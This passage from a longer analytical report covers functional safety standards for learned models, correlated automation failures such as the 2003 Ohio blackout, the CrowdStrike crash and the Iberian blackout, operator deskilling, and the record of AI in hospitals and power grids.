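| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model plans deliveries on a separate computer |

The second scale has three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology entirely under existing safety standards. Class II technology doesn't fully fit those standards, but additional methods can fill the gap. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. One product can contain technology from more than one class. The software library that runs a neural network's arithmetic may be Class I, while the trained network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

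Existing standards are enough for Class I at every usage level. They are also enough for any class at level D, because the AI is kept separate. At the other levels, Class II needs extra requirements, and ISO/IEC knew of no adequate requirements for Class III when the report came out in January 2024. Models that keep learning during operation are acceptable only at level D.

Level C matters most for the factory plans of diffusion-first governments. A learned controller in a cement kiln is outside the safety function, but it can drive the kiln towards danger more often than the old controller did, so the trip has to act more often. ISO/IEC's scheme puts the controller at level C for that reason, so a Class III model would have no accepted route there either. However, the scheme is only an example in an advisory document and doesn't prohibit anyone from installing such a controller.

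For Class II, ISO/IEC describes two ways to build confidence. Engineers can try to extract an understandable account of what the model does, which is harder but would ideally let them treat it as Class I. Or they can examine how the developer built and tested the model. They check that the data include every hazardous situation from the hazard analysis in all its reasonable variations, that there are enough diverse examples, and that small changes in the input don't change the result. A simple safety monitor can also limit what the model does while it runs.

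ISO/IEC also recommends combining redundant models that differ in their developers, training data, sensors or hardware. But it is too optimistic in saying that independently trained models are unlikely to make errors on the same test cases, because the experiments with student and AI programmers suggest otherwise. A plant should measure how often its models fail on the same cases before claiming much safety credit for a second model.

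### The standards now in preparation

ISO/IEC is turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, which will supplement the existing functional safety standards. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, describes requirements for AI used inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and in the design of safety functions. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. According to BSI, the British standards body, industries find safety-critical AI hard to adopt because the existing general standards don't cover it comprehensively.

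BSI reports that AI and functional safety specialists are writing ISO/IEC TS 22440 in a joint working group. The specification was still in draft in 2026. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April, so several steps remained before publication.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date. IEC (2026) lists a clarification of how the standard applies to AI among the main changes to Part 1. A draft scope that BSI put out for comment applies the standard to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with the extra requirements in TS 22440. If the final text kept that wording, some learned models would have a recognised route into safety functions for the first time, though the route would not be complete until TS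 22440 was ready.

Other changes are relevant to learned models. Part 3, on software, adds requirements for regression testing (IEC (2026) gives the full list), which means checking that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. A nightly or quarterly model update would need this check. According to IEC's summary, Part 2 introduces requirements on common-cause failures, and Part 7 adds explanations and examples for evidence from equipment already in use. These changes apply to particular safety systems and their components, and the published summaries don't mention failures shared between sites.

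### Should learned models stay outside the safety function?

Many safety engineers would keep learned models out of the functions that prevent accidents. In *AI and Functional safety*, a presentation to automation engineers, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) foresee AI inside such functions only "in rare cases". They see more promise in support work, such as checking a new hazard analysis against old ones or sorting failure reports. For the rare cases, they list steps that existing standards don't cover, including a hazard analysis of the AI itself, preparation of its data, and monitoring of its inputs and outputs after installation.

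The case for excluding learned models is strongest where a simple rule works. Overheated air is dangerous whatever the milk is like, and a thermometer can detect it. Using a learned model in the trip that shuts off the gas would add problems of specification and testing for little benefit. A learned model could still optimise the burner, as long as the trip had its own thermometer and valve.

Supporters of qualification have a better case where no simple rule exists. For example, a robot may have to stop when a person gets too close. A light beam can stop it whenever anything crosses, but the beam can't distinguish a worker from a pallet, so production may stop constantly or staff may be tempted to disable the beam. A camera with a learned model could make the distinction. No one can write a complete specification of what people look like in images, so requiring one would rule out this function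 altogether. Car engineers already have this problem. iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* summarises a framework that covers data quality, testing, safeguards against failure, and the evidence needed to argue that the whole vehicle is safe.

Myklebust recommends a similar approach called a safety case, in which the developer argues that the system is safe and gives evidence for each step of the argument. A safety case can cover matters that IEC 61508 leaves out. It also gives the developer more choice over which evidence to present, so its value depends heavily on assessors who are willing and able to reject a weak argument.

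The adoption of programmable controllers gives supporters some encouragement because it shows that the safety profession can accept new technology, but it does not show that the profession will find a way to accept learned models. When the controllers arrived in the 1980s, many engineers doubted that they belonged in safety systems. Lundteigen recalls their objections that software was less transparent than relays, could hide faults for years, was too easy to change, and was developed with immature methods. Over the following decades, engineers answered these objections with restricted languages, better tools and independent certification, and programmable safety systems are now routine. All four objections apply to learned models today, but the earlier solutions kept the written specification and made the code simpler, and neither is possible with a large neural network.

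A model can also take a role between the two positions by helping to maintain a conventional trip (level A2). Suppose that a model spots half of the single-channel trip's hidden faults soon after they appear, and technicians repair them. The average probability of failure on demand falls from 4.4 × 10⁻³ to 2.2 × 10⁻³. If the model stops working, the probability returns to 4.4 × 10⁻³. But if the owner uses the improvement to justify testing every two years instead of every year, safety comes to depend on the model, because the probability is 4.4 × 10⁻³ while the model works and 8.8 × 10⁻³ if it stops.

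In many factories, the need to qualify a learned model for safety use depends on whether conventional equipment can detect the danger and stop it without the model's help. If it can, the model only needs to be kept separate from that equipment. If not, qualifying the model is worth attempting, probably at the lower integrity levels first, because handling 30 or 300 realistic demands without a failure is achievable and handling 30,000 seldom is.

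### One safe plant and a thousand safe plants

All of these methods assess one plant, or one safety function, at a time. A certificate that the dryer meets its accident target is equally valid whether the other dryers fail independently or on the same day, because the failure rate at each site is the same in both cases, as in the earlier calculation with 1,000 sites. β covers faults shared by two channels of one trip, but the model has no term for faults shared between plants.

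Independent safety layers still greatly limit the damage. Suppose a shared model overheats 1,000 dryers at once, and every plant has the alarm and shutdown system from the earlier example, working independently of the model and of each other. About 100 alarms fail to bring a response, and one dryer, on average, has an accident. If the model also suppresses the alarms, the average rises to ten accidents. Keeping the model out of the safety layers therefore matters more across a fleet than in a single plant.

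The other 990 dryers shut down, which counts as a success in functional safety, because the discipline mainly concerns injury and environmental damage, and stopping is the safe state for most machines. Even a trip that stops a healthy machine by mistake counts as a *safe failure*. For the milk supply, however, 990 simultaneous stoppages are a serious failure. On a power grid, simultaneous stoppages can be dangerous, because disconnecting a generator protects it, but disconnecting hundreds at once can black out a region. A hospital often has no such safe state, since its patients still need care when a system switches itself off.

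Certification can also spread a mistake. Manufacturers usually have a product certified and sell it with a safety manual, so that plants don't have to repeat the whole assessment. A specialist assessor will probably find more faults than individual plants would, but any fault the assessor misses reaches every buyer, and buyers have good reason not to look for faults in a certified product. The certificate may also not cover deliberate attacks, since IEC 61508 sets no security requirements of its own outside the hazard analysis.

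## What do past automation failures show, and can operators take over?

Functional safety assesses one plant at a time, so the best evidence about many sites failing together comes from accidents. Investigators have reconstructed several large failures of conventional automation, some to the second. None was caused by a learned model. They are also unusually severe, so they can show how such failures unfold but not how often they happen.

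### Silent alarms in Ohio, 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). It began in northern Ohio, in the territory of the power company FirstEnergy. The task force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, traces events in the company's control room that afternoon.

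FirstEnergy's last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the system kept collecting correct measurements, and operators could still control their equipment. But they couldn't watch thousands of readings at once, so they relied on alarms to know where to look. FirstEnergy had no alarm for alarm system failures, and its operators took the silence to mean that the grid was fine.

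Having a backup server did not help. When the main server failed at 14:41, its programs moved automatically to the backup, including the stalled alarm program, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. In the beta-factor model, β was 1 for this fault. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and saw that every process was running, but the alarm program was still frozen, and they did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving. Some paper charts on the control room wall kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading, and the task force found no sign that any operator noticed.

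Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major power lines short-circuited against overgrown trees, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Other organisations could see some of this because FirstEnergy's computers were still sending them accurate data. A neighbouring utility had already phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, but the FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. Control room staff also did not change their understanding of the grid's condition after calls from a nuclear plant and two regional grid operators.

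The Midwest's regional operator should have been able to warn FirstEnergy that its grid was no longer secure. But an analyst there had switched off the automatic runs of its grid model to fix a data error, then forgotten to switch them back on and gone to lunch. The operator's tools were not fully working again until 16:04, about two minutes before the blackout began to spread. FirstEnergy's software was down the same afternoon for an unrelated reason, which shows that two safeguards can fail at the same time without a common cause.

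FirstEnergy's operators told their technicians about the missing alarms at 15:42. They discussed a full restart but decided against it, because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even fewer tools during the restart.

NERC, the organisation that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, attributes the blackout in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) to the people and organisations that had failed to prevent problems with the alarm program and the trees, rather than to the problems themselves. That is fair for the trees, which had grown for years, but the silent alarms mattered because operators lost more than an hour in which they might have acted.

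### One file on millions of computers, 2024

The security company CrowdStrike sells software that runs deep inside Windows and regularly receives small files describing new methods of attack. CrowdStrike released one of these files at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that loaded the file crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes.

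Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike file crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. But many of them belonged to large organisations, and Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* lists airlines, banks and health services among those hit. An airline and a hospital share almost no equipment or staff and don't depend on each other, so someone studying the hospital's safety would have had no reason to mention the airline.

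CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of file that had 21 input fields, when the program that read the files received only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every earlier file allowed any value in the last field. The file of 19 July was the first to require a specific value there. The program tried to read the missing value and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's tool for checking files before release had approved the file because it, too, was designed to expect all 21 values.

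The months of trouble-free use were therefore weak evidence of safety, because nothing had used the faulty part. Recovery was slow because computers that crashed on startup often could not download the fix, so someone had to repair them by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the machines to be back online.

### Data centres that left the grid together, 2024 and 2026

Northern Virginia has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres. At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a transmission line there from lightning failed and short-circuited the line. Grid equipment automatically tries to reconnect a line after a fault, since most faults clear within moments. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit. NERC's *Incident Review* reports that the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, for less than a tenth of a second each time, and that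 the grid's own protection worked correctly throughout.

Many of the data centres counted dips and switched to backup power after a set number, typically three within a minute, then stayed on it until a person reconnected them to the grid. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand.

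The rule makes sense for any single data centre, because repeated dips may mean that worse is coming and its own generators can keep the computers running. But grid operators had planned for the sudden loss of large power stations, and had not expected so many customers to disconnect at once. Voltage rose to 7% above its nominal level, and operators switched off equipment to lower it. Nobody lost power as a result. NERC found that the sites used several types of backup system with many variations, but one similar setting was enough to account for most of the loss.

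A larger event followed in the same area on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took a single line out of service. PJM reports that 2,970 megawatts of data centre demand disconnected first. The sudden loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. The 2024 event was mostly a common-mode failure, in which many sites reacted the same way to the same voltage dips. The 2026 event also involved propagation, because the first disconnection helped cause the second.

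PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said the data centres were too sensitive and were disconnecting too early. The industry had already seen this problem with wind and solar plants, whose electronics used to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM approved voluntary guidelines for those plants in 2019, and seven years later the same problem had appeared among electricity customers.

### Twenty-four seconds in Spain, 2025

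On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their whole electricity supply. According to Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and took 16 hours to restore power fully, while Portugal lost 5,900 megawatts and took 12 hours. A panel of 49 experts investigated, and ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the panel's conclusions.

The problem was excessive voltage. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines push voltage up. Around noon, the Spanish and French operators noticed oscillations in the grid and followed an agreed procedure, switching on more lines and reducing the flow between the two countries. This stopped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range.

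ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the times of the main events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation trips in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts trips in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts trips across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

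Each generator that disconnected stopped helping to control voltage, so voltage rose for those that remained and more of them tripped. An automatic defence plan then cut off customers in both countries, as designed. Cutting off customers helps when a grid is short of generation, but it cannot fix high voltage, because it leaves more lines lightly loaded, which raises voltage.

The panel found no single root cause for the blackout. Many generators' protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid. The first transformer tripped on overvoltage protection when the transmission side was at 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's upper limit of 435 (Gouverneur, 2025, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*). Wind and solar plants did not adjust their reactive power in response to voltage, and some conventional power stations absorbed less than they should have. According to pv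 magazine, the operators could not see this shortfall in real time.

In the Iberian blackout, operators had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to switch it on by hand. About 58% of its capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. The Iberian grid separated from France 24 seconds after the first large trip. According to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, one of the panel's lessons is that automation should replace this kind of manual switching. Manual control is therefore not always the safer fallback, and on a power grid it can contribute to a blackout.

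### Seven outages in a week, November 2026

The outages of November 2026 show how easily people can mistake a cluster of failures for a common cause. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, and Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, collected the explanations:

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
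| 11 November | Microsoft | An old defect in a network fix, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug affecting internal hardware |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A technology problem, not further described |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
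| 17 November | Marriott | A technical issue with sign-ins |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance of an internal network |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Chance is a plausible explanation. Walker reports that Downdetector, a service that tracks outages, typically records five major ones in 30 days, and had recorded only three in the 30 days to mid-November. If major outages occur independently at the usual rate, about one week in nine will have three or more. The week was unusual in how many people noticed the outages, with nearly 6 million problem reports in the United States, the most in a year.

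These explanations came mostly from the organisations responsible, within days, and some are too vague to check. The FAA's case shows how long the details can stay in dispute. Its network became unstable at 17 of its 22 main control centres, and flights stayed on the ground for more than four hours. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a switch from copper to fibre. The router's manufacturer said the device had worked as the installer configured it. The head of the FAA told Congress that the contractor's new router had been connected to a flawed fibre line, according to AP's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026). All three accounts involve a router and the dispute is over who was responsible,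 so it does not support the idea of a hidden link with Microsoft or the banks.

The one reported link to AI is indirect. In October, researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. *Websites struggle after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (AP, 2026) describes governments and companies working through the night to install updates. The following month, the fix disrupted an internal NSA network for three days, though no AI system was running the network. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not come back up after staff patched them.

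The Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested that AI systems that write and change code could be contributing to the outages more directly. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage, and the engineer Liz Fong-Jones told Walker that cascading failures of this kind go back decades. The November outages are poor evidence for claim (a), that wide deployment makes simultaneous failures more likely. But the NSA case suggests one way this could happen. If AI finds flaws in common software faster, thousands of organisations will have to install the same urgent update in the same week, with little time to test it.

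### Bainbridge's ironies

When automation fails, a person is supposed to take over. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft, explains why this is hard. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they can automate only the parts they know how to specify. The operator is left with the parts that were too difficult to automate, and also has to watch the automatic system and take over if it goes wrong.

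People are poorly suited to both duties. Bainbridge cites laboratory research in which even motivated people could not watch a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice if the alarms stop working, and FirstEnergy's control room had no provision for that twenty years later. An automatic controller can also conceal a growing fault by compensating for it, so the operator learns of the fault only when the controller can no longer compensate. If the controller makes decisions faster than a person can, or from more information, the operator can judge only whether the results look reasonable.

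Operators who take over need up-to-date knowledge of the process and skills that fade without practice. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. An operator who steps in during an emergency gets no such preparation. The first operators of an automated plant can draw on years of manual work, but their replacements will have only watched. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

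The more reliable the learned model is, the less practice staff get at running the milk dryer by hand. A plant with three shifts a day has about 1,100 shifts a year. If the model fails in one shift out of 100, staff run the dryer by hand about eleven times a year. At one failure in 10,000 shifts, they do so about once in nine years, and the operator on duty may never have done it before.

### How fast do people lose skills?

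Later evidence suggests that the speed at which skills fade, which Bainbridge did not measure, depends on the skill. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots could mostly still handle the aircraft, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. This matters for control rooms, where operators who take over mainly have to work out what is going on.

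*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of AI and lost skill. It covers four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. After the software arrived, they used it for only some examinations, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after.

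The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, this rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

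It is less certain that the doctors lost skill, because the study compared two periods and other things changed between them. The centres did 795 of the study's colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried in the later period. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture. Even in examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was below the earlier rate without it. If AI helps at all, something else was probably lowering detection. That could be a loss of skill, since a less attentive doctor will do worse with the software too, but it could equally be workload or a change in patients.

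Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software's marker, a habit they might drop within days of working without it. The study did not follow them without AI for long enough to find out. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test all of them repeatedly without it. Until someone does that, the Polish result gives hospitals a reason to check their doctors' unaided performance, but it is too uncertain to use for estimating how fast people in other jobs lose their skills.

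### When every site needs an operator

Even a fully skilled operator can only be in one place at a time. Suppose a company has thirty dryers, each at a different plant, and the model at each plant fails in one shift out of 100. Running a dryer by hand takes one extra operator, and the company keeps three on standby for the whole group. If the plants fail independently, three would look like a generous reserve, because four or more plants would need help in the same shift only about once in four years.

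Then a faulty update disables the model at all thirty plants. Three dryers keep running and twenty-seven stop. If the repair takes two days, the company needs thirty operators for each of six shifts, and it cannot borrow them from a competitor whose copy of the same model has also failed.

The company could instead train people at each plant to take over. That would provide enough operators, but each crew would get less practice, because it would handle only its own plant's failures, while a standby team would handle those of all thirty. It would also cost money that the owner probably hoped to save by installing the model. As the model becomes more reliable, the expense of a large manual crew becomes harder to justify, and the crew that remains has less experience.

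Dryers can stop safely while they wait, but hospitals have to keep treating patients. If their triage or scheduling software fails, staff have to do its work on top of their usual jobs. Temporary staff are hard to find when every hospital in the region needs them on the same night.

### Which lessons apply to learned models?

The lessons of CrowdStrike's failure apply almost unchanged to learned models. The failure came from how the company checked and distributed a file, and suppliers of learned models also send files to many customers at once, as the Cloudflare outage showed. The lessons of the cascades in Spain and Virginia apply too, because those cascades depended on the physics of the grid. Voltage rises when certain generators or customers disconnect, whether a fixed rule or a learned model gave the command.

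Silent failure is likely to be a worse problem with learned models than it was at FirstEnergy. The company's alarms stopped altogether, but anyone who looked at its charts could see the flat lines. A learned model given a frozen or faulty reading will usually still produce an answer, and the answer may look normal. An operator who suspects something is wrong needs information that does not pass through the model, such as the phone calls that FirstEnergy's operators received and dismissed.

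The dip-counting rule in Virginia is only a partial match for a learned controller. NERC learned of the rule by talking to the data centres' owners, and an owner can change the number from three to five. A learned controller may have no such number to find, so engineers might discover the shared behaviour only by testing or after an accident. However, thirty models adapted to different plants might not all react at once, unlike sites with the same fixed threshold. That would spread out the disconnections and give grid operators more time. The Virginia events involved only fixed rules, so they can't show which effect is larger.

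A learned model may also be harder to repair than conventional software. CrowdStrike's engineers could identify one missing value and correct it. A weakness in a learned model may have no single location, and returning to the previous version helps only if that version lacks the same weakness. The difference is one of degree, because conventional software can also contain an undetected fault for months, as CrowdStrike's did.

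Whether an operator can take over depends on how much time the process allows and how much the operator knows when the trouble starts. FirstEnergy's operators had more than an hour and working controls, but did not know they needed to act. Operators in Spain knew that voltage was fluctuating, but had only seconds to deal with the collapse. A milk dryer or cement kiln often changes slowly enough for a person to step in, if they have independent readings and recent practice. China's manufacturing and energy plans include millisecond adjustments, which are too fast for a person to take over, so the fallback would have to be another automatic system.

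## What is the record of learned models in hospitals, grids and factories so far?

Learned models have a much shorter record than the conventional automation that failed in Ohio and Spain. Most of the good evidence about them comes from hospitals, because medicine already had clinical trials, device regulators and journals that print disappointing results. Power companies and manufacturers rarely have to publish how well their software works.

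### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it, and helped them spot suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women who were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022.

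The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. This rate is a good test of screening because many interval cancers are ones that screening missed.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
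| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but chance could easily explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed only to show that AI was no more than 20% worse than two radiologists, and it narrowly succeeded. The gain in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

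The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, which matches the 29% increase that Lund University reports. The AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 65 or so extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell which were which.

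A safety engineer would also question the trial's use of one AI system both to guide the first radiologist and to score whether a second one should look. If the software misses a cancer, it weakens both safeguards at once. The trial's results are good even with the ordinary misses this causes, but they do not include the effects of a faulty update that lowers scores across a whole country, or of the gradual loss of skill that the Polish colonoscopy study hinted at.

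### Recalls of medical devices in the United States

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recall records as of November 2024 for 950 AI-enabled devices the agency had cleared. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, and delayed or lost function caused 44. In a recall, the manufacturer may withdraw the device or only correct it, often with a software fix.

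About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the same route, 510(k), which does not require manufacturers to test a device prospectively on people. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds, which Lee and colleagues suggest may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. Large companies may also be better at finding faults and filing recalls. The American health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

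A recall of an AI-enabled medical device can have a cause other than its software, such as a bad cable in a scanner. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024 and counted 43 with recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the products that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of those that are software alone. Recalls were also more common among devices without a clinical performance study (7.8%) than among those with one (2.6%), but this link was much less certain once the researchers accounted for other differences. Users and manufacturers most often reported problems with how people used the device.

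The size of each recall matters more for correlated failure than the number of recalls. Lee and colleagues' figures add up to about 1.8 million units, an average of nearly 10,000 per recall, so one fault can be present in thousands of devices at the same time. The figures don't show that the devices failed on the same day, and most such faults probably affect one patient at a time.

### The Epic sepsis model, then and now

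Epic Systems, an American supplier of medical records software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. This is the model whose alerts surged when Covid-19 arrived. Researchers outside the company then tested it on their own patients, with poor results. They measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across these tests.

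One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the warning often added little. Epic replaced the model in 2022 with a version that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems:

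| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Regression | Decision trees, tuned at each site |
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better at every site, but it still raises many false alarms. At a setting that catches 60% of cases, staff must check four to eight patients for each real case. The researchers measured predictions, not survival, so their results don't show whether the earlier warnings saved anyone.

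Local tuning also made the installations less alike, so the hospitals no longer run quite the same model. Catching 60% of cases required an alarm threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alarms.

Two parts of this history matter for a country that wants fast adoption. First, it took independent researchers with access to patient records to expose the weakness in version 1. Incident reports were unlikely to do so, because a patient the model misses looks like any other late diagnosis. Second, a better model does not automatically replace a worse one. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

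### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

Open-weight language models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, spread through China's hospitals in weeks, whereas Epic's model spread over years. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's top 100 hospitals. The first announced its installation on 10 February 2025, and a month later there were 37. By late June the researchers had found 58 installations at 48 hospitals. Nationwide, at least 300 hospitals were using DeepSeek by early March, according to The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025). Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, put the number at over 820 by May.

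Jiang and colleagues found that 35 of the 58 installations help with diagnosis and 23 recommend treatment or medication. Only 21 announcements clearly mentioned any assessment before installation, and 13 gave results. None explained how the hospital had done the testing. Announcements are partly publicity, so some hospitals may have tested more carefully than they reported.

A team of researchers in China warned in *JAMA*, a leading American medical journal, that "plausible but factually incorrect outputs" from AI models could put patients at substantial risk, The Star reported. One of them, the ophthalmologist Wong Tien Yin of Tsinghua University, told The Wire China that nobody had clearly defined how a hospital should train, evaluate, test and monitor such a model. Wong's greatest fear was that misdiagnoses and tragic accidents would destroy trust and set medical AI back by years, but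 Wong did not mean that these had already happened.

Yang and colleagues tested seven models on the admission notes of real patients from ten Chinese hospitals. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, diagnosed 30 of 47 cases correctly (64%), tying with an OpenAI model for the best result. With so few cases, R1's true rate could be between about 50% and 76%. The researchers also translated the notes into English and left out cases that depended on looking at scans. Hospitals that have since moved to newer models may do better. The most important limitation is that the study tested the models alone. A doctor who reads R1's suggestion has also met the patient, and may reject a wrong answer or persuade themselves that it is right.

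Jiang and colleagues found 27 studies of DeepSeek on clinical cases, with a median of 21 cases each, but none had tested a model that one of these hospitals was using. *The “DeepSeek effect” and the adoption–integration gap of generative artificial intelligence* surveyed Chinese critical-care doctors at academic hospitals before and after DeepSeek's release. The share using generative AI rose from 65% to 94%, but the share with any training in it stayed at about 13%. The doctors volunteered for an online survey, so the true levels may be lower.

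Fewer than half of these hospitals' announcements named a version of DeepSeek's model, and all of those named R1. At least 37 of the 58 installations run privately, mostly on a hospital's own systems, so an outage at DeepSeek would not stop them and a bad update could not reach them all overnight. But private copies of the same model start with the same weaknesses. If R1 tends to mistake one rare disease for a common one, hundreds of hospitals could make that mistake over several years, with one or two cases each, and no one would have a reason to connect them. Each hospital would also have to correct its copy separately.

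### Power grids

Chinese accounts of AI on the grid describe what companies have installed more than how well it works. Xinhua says models from State Grid and two other large companies have made operations more efficient. But neither Xinhua nor Seetao's summary of the energy regulator's annual report gives figures for forecasting errors, fuel saved or outages prevented. The most specific numbers are the Wu River model's stated accuracy and the adoption rate among State Grid's dispatchers, and neither comes with a comparison to the method the AI replaced.

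Better forecasts could let grid operators hold much less power in reserve. On a grid with 50,000 megawatts of demand, cutting the typical error from 3% to 2% means 500 megawatts less to cover at short notice, about the output of a medium-sized power station. But an operator who then cuts reserves by 500 megawatts also depends on the model on unusual days. In the storm of December 2022, ERCOT's and PJM's forecasts were both off by 8%, which on this grid would be 4,000 megawatts. One such day would barely change the average error for a normal year.

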